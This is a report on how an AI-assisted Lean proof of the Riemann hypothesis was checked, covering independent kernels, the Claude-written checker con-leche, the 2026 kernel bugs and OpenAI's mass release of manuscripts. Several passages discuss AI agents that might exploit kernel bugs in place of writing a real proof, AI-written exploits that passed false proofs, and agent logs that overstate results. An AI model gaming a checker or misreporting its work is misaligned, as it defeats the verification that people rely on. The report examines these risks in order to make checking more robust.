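When Lean compiles a file, it turns the source code into terms and passes them to the kernel. Compiling a large archive takes a powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he depended on the proof's developer for the computer he used to examine it.

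Critics of the Riemann proof did not need that kind of help. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 modules without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Schiller, who works at a university of applied sciences in Geneva, used a virtual machine with 20 cores and had to raise its memory from 31 to 62 gigabytes along the way. The build was slow, taking 52 hours, but many universities could run one like it.

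### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem called "riemannHypothesis" might state something other than the Riemann hypothesis if one of the 175,187 files had changed the meaning of a term in its statement. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems, with "sorry" in place of each proof. A program called Comparator then checks that the archive proves exactly those statements using only permitted axioms.

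*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a second tool had matched all five statements by 21:19 UTC on 20 November. Sutherland also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. This comparison matters because someone who could alter Mathlib could change the meaning of the hypothesis without touching the line that states it.

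### Is the proof valid?

Even if the first three answers are yes, a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried in 2026 that an AI agent might exploit such a bug because that was easier than writing the proof, although Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked to.

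The usual protection is to export the finished proof as a data file and run it through several checkers written by different people. This helps only to the extent that the checkers do not share errors. The export also protects the people doing the checking, because it is inert, whereas the original source could in theory contain malicious code. This proof called for extra caution because, as Maier notes, some of its code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

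Sutherland kept a public log of his checks. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release it stood as follows.

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished 16:43 |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
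| con-leche (newest version), on the full export | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted; five modules needed a higher step limit | Finished about 21:55 |
| Older con-leche and con-ron | Declined, because they do not support one type used in the proof | |
| lean4lean as packaged with a newer Lean | Could not read the older core library | |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, on the full export | Still running | |
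| Comparator from start to finish | Still running | |

Because Sutherland included the last four rows in the log, a reader can see that two checkers declined the proof and that neither found a mistake in it. He also posted the exported proof, a 7.7-gigabyte download, with the commands for checking it. Each file comes with a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, so two people can confirm they are checking the same proof. Repeating the Comparator run takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but anyone who mistrusts it can run the commands by hand.

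Other people soon repeated the main steps. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled the archive, listed the axioms, replayed every module through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 declarations behind the five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all four checks had finished without errors by 21 November.

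According to Maier, on the morning of 22 November Lean's default and paranoid kernels had still neither accepted nor rejected the full export, and Comparator had not finished its kernel stages. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the Comparator run.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a shorter rewrite of the proof, about 76,000 lines of code, which made that test much easier to finish. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it in paranoid mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. His computing cluster does not allow the sandbox that normally isolates this test, but Sutherland got the same result in sandboxed runs. The two versions of the proof use different releases of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions had changed between them. The top-level definitions are the same, but he has not formally checked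 that the two sets of statements are equivalent.

### An objection from inside the code

One critic, Nielsen, found an apparently serious flaw in the archive. The proof of the final theorem uses a condition that is supposed to express a geometric property, but the code defines it as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

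Schiller tested this objection on his own build. He traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the final theorem refers to, directly or indirectly, and confirmed that the empty condition is among them. He found places where the code passes it along, but no sign that any step extracts information from it. Including an empty condition would not invalidate the proof in any case. A proof that contains the useless line 2 = 2 is still a proof if the other lines establish the result, and the kernel checks that they do. To overturn the result, a critic would have to show that the statement is wrong, that the code bypassed the kernel or that the checking software is faulty. Schiller also searched all the source files for common ways of bypassing the kernel and found none that installed an unchecked result.

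Nielsen's objection failed, but the exchange went much as Longino would want. Nielsen found a real oddity and published it, and someone else could test whether it mattered without needing anything from Anthropic.

### The statement of 21 November

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared at 13:55 on the day after the release. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it. The communities go through Buzzard's four questions in order and certify that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They report that dozens of people compiled the archive and produced the same export, that two tools matched the statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof.

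They list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but a day later Maier described that run as unfinished. The two accounts may refer to different people's runs. The discrepancy matters little to the result because Sutherland had already replayed every module through Lean's kernel on the first day.

Earlier proofs that were too large for referees took far longer to settle. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. The proof combined about 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation, and after years of work the referees were reportedly "99% certain" of it. Hales began a formal proof in 2003, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014. The Riemann proof took about a day to check, largely because the developer had released it in a form that a computer could check.

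Fukui argues that once people have fixed a formal statement, peer review no longer has to establish whether a proof is correct. People still have to choose the statement before the proof and try to understand afterward why the theorem is true. This argument fits the Riemann hypothesis, where experts had settled the statement in advance, better than the finite simple groups, where no one had read the definitions before the proof arrived.

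### A theorem without an explanation

By 21 November, the community had accepted the theorem that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, along with the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions. The theorem does not cover the wider families of functions that some mathematicians include in the "generalized" hypothesis. Others could use the result immediately. Maier reports that someone combined it with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

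Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

Torres also describes the opposite case. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in the proof, and he added a note saying so. Masullo's draft had an argument people could read but no certificate, so readers had to judge whether it was correct.

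### Attempts at a readable account

Work on an explanation started immediately. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that still need proofs. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument as fourteen components and links each step to the Lean source, so readers can at least find each part in the archive.

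By the end of November there was also a complete prose account. Liu (2026), *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, follows Sernau's shorter arrangement for about 700 pages and relies on published mathematics, without referring to the Lean code. It extends an earlier paper by Liu on the Riemann hypothesis to all Dirichlet L-functions. The introduction gives enough detail for a rough description of how the proof works.

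The proof begins with a weighted sum over the prime powers up to x. Subtracting the expected value leaves a remainder R(x). If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than some β > 1/2, R(x) would exceed x^(β−1) for arbitrarily large x. To prove the hypothesis, it is therefore enough to show that R(x) never rises much above x^(−1/2) once x is large, and no lower bound is needed.

Liu gets this bound by estimating one volume from above and below. The volume belongs to a family of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. The construction passes them through a chain of m theta lifts, each of which turns forms attached to one group into forms attached to another. The upper estimate contains a term of −m times a rescaled version of the remainder, so a large positive remainder would make the volume small. The lower estimate comes from number theory and shows that the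 volume can't be that small. Comparing the two estimates shows that m times the remainder is at most a small error, because the largest terms either cancel or help the bound. The chain has about √x steps, and dividing by √x gives the required bound on R(x), up to a factor of an arbitrarily small power of x.

This also explains a remark in Alpöge's note. He was trying to adapt Sergei Stepanov's method, which handles a simpler version of the problem using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times, so the proof uses the chain of theta lifts instead. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of length √x, a detail he expected to astonish other mathematicians. In Liu's outline, the exponent of 1/2 comes from that length.

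Liu's text is a large step towards an argument that people can explain, but it is less certain to be correct than the Lean proof. It is ordinary prose, which AI systems helped to draft and audit, so no kernel has checked it and readers have to find any errors themselves. Liu thanks one reader, Kaiwen Jin, for finding an error. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a much shorter attempt, followed on 2 December. It briefly derives the analytic part but states that it does not derive the main arithmetic bound, which is the hard part of the proof. Anyone who wants to read an argument for that bound still has to work through hundreds of pages.

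## When the developer's model builds the checker: con-leche and the Lean kernel

Claude helped produce the Riemann proof and also had a large part in checking it. Andrew Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, and Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that accepted the proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), two Claude models, Fable and Opus, programmed con-leche and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's heavy supervision at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is its chief architect.

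An independent critic's errors should not share a source with the developer's, and con-leche seems to fail that condition. If Claude gets a rule of Lean's logic wrong, it could write a bad proof and then a checker that accepts it. Lean's own kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, so a sceptic could ignore con-leche. But con-leche was by far the fastest checker, and the Lean and Mathlib communities also cited it, along with its Rust version con-ron, in answer to the worry that the proof might rely on a flaw in Lean's logic itself. An ordinary checker can't address that worry because it applies the same logic.

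### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

For years people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false proof, but discoveries spiked in 2026 as AI models became stronger. Patrick Hulin found one such bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof passed Lean's kernel only because of a bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of it.

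A week-old version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in a different programming language, had also accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs, although the shared failure had seemed to count against using a second checker. The official kernel had left out one check. The old nanoda made that check but left out another, and the disproof got past both checkers. Someone had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available, a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

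The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part of the code from the kernel. So a programmer can copy an error from one checker to another even when no AI is involved.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by the case for independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he compares keeping proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it won't start when the first one breaks down. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He would rather have a very small kernel and derive everything else from it.

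Several such cases turned up within weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. The Lean (2026) release notes for 21 August describe two exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for another bug. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on a different bug. These cases are good evidence that a second checker would often stop a false proof. They don't show one doing so in ordinary use, because people had looked for the faults deliberately and then tried them on nanoda. The cases also don't affect Paulson's case for small kernels.

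Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. Since version 4.35, one command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. A "paranoid" mode also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a hardened build of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, now compares 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones.

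Breitner has not seen an agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, and knows only of publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. He is well placed to notice such cases, but this is one person's experience, and future models may behave differently. A checker proven correct would protect against such an exploit whatever the agent's motives.

### What con-leche's proof establishes

On 30 July Breitner asked Claude for a modified version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After some weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical and he abandoned it. Con-leche instead relies on a single proof, completed in advance, that covers everything the program will ever accept.

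The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of Lean definitions and theorems, such as the whole exported Riemann proof. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term, so if con-leche accepts a proof, the set assigned to the statement must have a member. The set assigned to False is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, although a kernel with a soundness bug can.

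A consistent system may still prove some false statements, but if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis unless the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, some whole number would violate Robin's inequality, and a finite calculation would show it. Lean could prove that calculation correct, which would contradict Alpöge's theorem and make Lean inconsistent.

Claude wrote the consistency proof, and the official Lean kernel checks it. This is somewhat circular, since distrust of that kernel was the reason for building con-leche, but a kernel bug would matter only if Claude's proof contained an error of exactly the kind that the bug lets through. Other checkers can also examine the proof. The Arena's test files include a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, which appears to be the checker's own Lean code. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including nanoda and lean4lean.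 Two reject it, but they also reject Lean's core library, and the other seven decline it or run out of time.

Many people could check that file on a laptop. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists 3.6 minutes and 7 gigabytes of memory for the official kernel, and its *Checker "nanoda"* lists 84.5 seconds and about one gigabyte for nanoda.

The proof also needs an assumption from outside Lean, that a certain set theory is consistent, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The proof's model follows one that Carneiro built. The paper *Lean4Lean* uses as background his earlier result that Lean is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. No program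 can test the proof's assumption, but set theorists have used it for decades without finding a contradiction, and it has nothing to do with Claude.

### What con-ron adds

The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code, not the compiled program that the computer runs. A bug in the compiler, or in the runtime (the supporting code that handles memory and large numbers), could cause a correct checker to give wrong results.

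Faults at this level occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in a low-level function for handling text, not in the kernel's logic. Staff at the security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault affects stable versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann archive. Lean's August release notes describe a memory fault that could also lead to a proof of False but did not affect nanoda, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime.

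Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas to prove that the resulting program, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to produce the same wrong answer in both languages, which de Moura considers very unlikely. But the argument also requires trusting Aeneas, because if it misrepresented the Rust code, the theorem would be about a different program.

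The table lists the parts of the chain, with the people or models that made them.

| Part of the chain | Who made it | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann proof in Lean | Alpöge and Claude | Run the public export through any checker that supports it |
| The definition of the hypothesis | Mathlib's contributors | Read one line of Lean and the definitions behind it |
| The first day's log of checks | Sutherland, using Claude Code | Repeat the published commands and compare the hashes |
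| The con-leche program | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Build it from source, which takes about two minutes |
| Con-leche's consistency proof | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Run it through the official kernel or nanoda |
| The official kernel | Lean's developers | Compare its verdicts with those of other kernels |
| Nanoda | Chris Bailey | Compare its verdicts with those of other kernels |
| The model of Lean in set theory | Mario Carneiro | Read his argument; the assumption behind it has no test |
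| Con-ron | Breitner, using AI and Aeneas | Build it with a Rust compiler and recheck its proof |

### Why it matters less who wrote the checker

If Claude had misunderstood one of Lean's rules and built the misunderstanding into con-leche, con-leche would accept some environments that have no model, and the consistency theorem would be false. Claude could then have proved the theorem only if the official kernel and the other checkers that accept the proof had matching faults. Otherwise, the proof would fail even if Claude brought the same misunderstanding to both the checker and the proof. Carneiro has been working to prove the checker lean4lean correct, and de Moura similarly writes that completing the relevant part of that proof would have exposed the bug lean4lean had inherited.

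Another checker in the Arena, vow-lean-kernel, has no such proof. An agent wrote all of it with Claude Code, as a challenge for a new programming language called Vow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet it accepted two of the 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche rejected 94 and declined the other three. This comparison is only an illustration, since it covers two programs and 97 tests, and Breitner may well have used the public tests during con-leche's development. But Claude wrote both checkers, and only con-leche gives its users a proof to rely on rather than just a description. Because the two share an author, the Arena's total of 36 checkers also overstates the number of independent checks.

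Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a system in which AI provers write Lean proofs about cryptographic code in Rust. They say that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. This is true of the proofs if the kernel is sound, but the kernel doesn't check whether the right theorem was chosen. If Claude had stated con-leche's consistency theorem too weakly, every checker would still accept the proof. Someone has to read the theorem statement and the definitions of "accepts" and "model" behind it, and this is probably the most important part of Breitner's supervision.

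For the Riemann proof, con-leche also used a separate mode to compare the five theorems in the archive with the volunteers' challenge file. Its consistency theorem does not cover this comparison. An environment can be consistent and still contain a theorem other than the intended one, so consistency does not protect against an error in the comparison. The communities therefore needed Comparator, their second tool for making it.

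Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof only after an update added support for one type, and a consistency proof for the old version would not cover that addition. Sutherland records that the newer version ran in its "verified" mode, which suggests that the consistency proof had been updated too, but anyone relying on the result should recheck that proof for the exact version used. By 22 November, Maier also listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the export.

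The log of Claude Code's part in the checking, however, is only a report of what happened. An agent could run the wrong command, overlook a failure or summarise a result too generously, and no kernel would detect the mistake. Sutherland's published commands and hashes let other people catch such mistakes, and the dozens who compiled the archive got the same export. Anyone who reads the page without repeating the checks still has to trust Sutherland and, to some extent, Claude Code.

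A sceptic could also discard everything that Claude wrote or ran on the checking side and rely on Rubinstein's runs of the official kernel and nanoda. The sceptic would lose con-leche's speed and would have to rely on Carneiro's older argument, instead of con-leche, for assurance about the logic. The loss would be small, because the case for the theorem never depended on con-leche alone.

### Borrowed hardware

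Critics may also have to use the developer's hardware, as Buzzard did when he compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the company's 96-core machine. Nothing in Buzzard's account on Xena suggests that Anthropic interfered, but whoever controls a machine can withdraw access to it and can in principle control its output. A compilation on the developer's hardware is therefore weaker evidence than the same compilation elsewhere.

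The Riemann proof was longer but took less equipment to check. According to Sutherland's page, the full Comparator run needs 70 gigabytes of disk space and about a fifth of the memory in the machine that Buzzard borrowed, while con-leche needs only a tenth of that memory. The saving comes largely from the export, which lets a critic check the finished proof without compiling the archive. Schiller's build had shown that even a modest machine could compile the archive, given enough time. Buzzard may therefore have needed much less than Anthropic lent him, although the two archives could differ in how much memory they need.

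| Task | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzard's compilation of the Fermat proof | 500 GB available, on Anthropic's machine | Not stated |
| Schiller's compilation of the Riemann archive | 62 GB | 52 hours on 20 cores |
| Full Comparator run on the Riemann export | About 100 GB | Many hours |
| Con-leche on the Riemann export | About 50 GB | Under 4 minutes on 64 threads |
| Official kernel on the Arena's con-leche file | 7 GB | 3.6 minutes |

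Other members of the Lean community provided computing resources for the Riemann checks, so nobody had to ask Anthropic. Con-leche, a program written by Anthropic's model, roughly halved the memory that critics need, which also made them less dependent on Anthropic's computers.

This advantage may not last as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size. His team is working on more compact exports and on checkers that can process a proof in stages. Without them, it could again be that only a developer, or somebody using a developer's machine, can check the largest proofs.

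A tool borrowed from the developer undermines a check when critics have only the tool's output to go on. It does little harm when it produces something that others can test without the developer's help, such as a formal proof or an export with a published hash, and someone has tested it. By this rule, con-leche's verdict on the Riemann proof counts as independent evidence as long as people have read con-leche's consistency theorem and rechecked the proof with other kernels. A successful compilation on Anthropic's machine counts only provisionally until someone gets the same export on a computer that Anthropic does not control.

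## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and the mathematicians' rules for release

Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, but they were all checking the same theorem. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had put 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems online at once. More than half of the manuscripts had no formal proof. Mathematicians had already written rules for such releases, the most detailed only a week before.

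### The rules

In autumn 2025 about 60 researchers and policymakers met in Leiden to discuss how automation would affect mathematics. The meeting led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the subject's main world body. The declaration lists values that its signatories want to preserve. For example, specific people should take credit for a result and answer for its correctness, and nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument, however long it is. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, picks out its main prescriptions: researchers should disclose their use of AI, every paper should go through peer review, and academics should get legal resources and public funding to keep up with companies.

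Sloman reports that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Peer review for every paper would therefore have been hard to provide. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom write in *AI and Mathematical Research*, a German position paper from September 2026, that people who use AI must not leave the scientific community to do all the work of presenting and verifying the results.

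By then OpenAI had been in two disputes over credit. In August it released solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. In September Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. OpenAI denied the accusation.

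OpenAI also announced that it had many more results, without giving details. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, responded by asking mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) contains recommendations that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported. A plurality can be less than half, so the recommendations may not have majority support even among respondents.

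The document opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. AGMAI has five rules for results that nobody understands yet:

1. Search the literature and cite earlier work, even if the model found the same ideas independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper.
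2. Deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes.
3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
4. Formalise each proof as far as possible, and state clearly how much of it the formalisation covers.
5. Explain how the model came to work on each problem, and how many comparable problems it failed to solve.

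The company should then help pay for the work of understanding its results. Existing non-profit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that neither the company nor AGMAI chooses which mathematicians to support.

These rules conflict slightly, because AGMAI also wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and formalising, rewriting and properly referencing hundreds of papers takes time. Companies may postpone a formalisation that would cause "unacceptable delays", but AGMAI does not say how long a delay must be to count as unacceptable.

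### What OpenAI released

OpenAI posted the manuscripts in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub and credited them to "OpenAI", naming no human authors. The company said it wanted "to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics", according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release in its first four days. OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and the release covers 372 of them. By their count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems the model tried. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which they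 value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI used a different procedure for its result on the Riemann zeta function, which probably cost much more.

That result, in a 199-page manuscript, rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a vertical strip of any fixed width. Another manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A third shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on one of the proofs: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

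OpenAI said it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its advice. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) names Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten among the group's members and writes that OpenAI released the results on the group's recommendation. AGMAI did want companies to publish significant results they already had, but it had also asked them not to produce results in this way.

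### How much of it Lean covers

The figures for Lean coverage vary, partly because people counted different things. Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own figure of 300 top-line results formalised in Lean, or 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after OpenAI withdrew three. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent problems and recorded a formalised headline result for 19, two of them after only a partial inspection.

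Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but says that in around 38 cases the code does not state, let alone prove, the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 where it does state the theorem, fewer than OpenAI's count of 300, though the two counts may use different units or dates.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. He calls this "already an impressive achievement", but a reader who sees Lean code next to the paper could easily conclude that a computer has checked the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that the company released the manuscripts before some formalisations were finished.

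He had no reason to expect the other formal proofs to fail, but for many of them nobody had yet worked through the four questions he recommends asking about a Lean proof. Some of the proofs are easy to check. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues link to a replication of the Lean check. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven specialists in formal proof, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written and formal versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways".

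Software may help with this. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a program that compares each item in a paper, including definitions, lemmas and theorems, with the paper's Lean code. By that measure, a paper with only one corollary formalised would count as mostly unformalised.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture. A wrong sign can ruin a proof because terms that should cancel add up instead. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would almost certainly have rejected the faulty argument if OpenAI had tried to formalise it.

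Within days the company had also revised 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

OpenAI lists the changes in a public history file. Critics can see which papers it withdrew, when and why, and look for other papers that use the same argument. They can also cite a fixed version of the repository, as Xie did when comparing theorem statements, so that readers can still follow their criticisms after later edits.

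The file does not record who found the sign error. If an outsider found it, somebody had read at least one of these papers closely within a day. If OpenAI's own model found it, that raises the question of why the company had not run the same check before the release. Because the file is a list of changes, it also does not show how many papers people have read without finding anything wrong. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that would be the error rate only if somebody had checked the other 705.

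The share with at least a small mistake is probably much higher. Liu describes OSVerify, a program from Liu's own group in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions still held after revision. The 11 were probably not a random sample, but if they were, one could be fairly confident that more than three-quarters of the manuscripts contain a mistake.

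OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra for this test, so OpenAI had built both the model that wrote the papers and the model that checked them. The two could easily share errors, but the checker found faults that the first model had missed, so their errors do not overlap completely. A checker's setup also seems to matter. In another of Liu's cases, twelve rounds of review by three leading models found no errors in a number theory paper, but OSVerify, running on an older model, then found one.

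### The release measured against AGMAI's rules

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model |
| Cite earlier work | Did so unevenly; Xie found rediscoveries without citations |
| Write papers in a normal, readable style | Mostly failed, according to Avigad and colleagues |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public change log |
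| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
| Formalise proofs and state how much Lean covers | Formalised about 42%; its records sometimes conflict |
| Explain the choice of problems and report failures | Reported roughly how many problems the model tried |

The ten reasoning summaries show why AGMAI asked for them. One manuscript proves a formula from the physics of disordered magnets. Xie found that its summary mentions two earlier works that the paper does not cite. Without the summary, a critic could have shown only that the paper resembled earlier work. Most of the results have no summary, so critics cannot check them this way.

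Readers complained most about the writing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told her husband, Aaronson, that OpenAI's paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

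AGMAI accepted that language models might not write as well as mathematicians, and asked only that companies do the best they can with them. OpenAI probably could have done better, because when Moshkovitz asked Astra what a central part of the proof achieves, it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered across the paper. OpenAI could have had a model do the same before publication.

The formalisation records are also unreliable in places. For a problem in operator algebras, Xie found that OpenAI's catalogue leaves out the Lean proof, while its documentation reports full coverage. An outsider would have to open the files to find out which is right.

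The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture or training, or whether it produced each proof in one attempt or by repeatedly consulting Lean. "This would never pass peer review," he wrote. He is right that outsiders cannot tell from what OpenAI released how capable the model is in other fields. But they can check a proof without those details, as the Riemann case showed. Marcus also complained that the failure rate was unknown, although the figure of 4,000 problems gives a rough idea of it.

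Access to the model also matters to mathematicians who want to build on the results. A company that keeps the model to itself can use it to explain and extend these proofs, while everyone else has to use weaker models or work through the text by hand.

### Objections and support

Some mathematicians objected to the release as a whole. The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had founded the month before, condemned it in a statement that said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Liu notes that M. Weinreich had argued in August for total opposition to the use of AI in mathematics. Others objected mainly to how OpenAI did it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) complains that the company, which has no obligation to academic rigour, neither formalised all the papers nor checked them.

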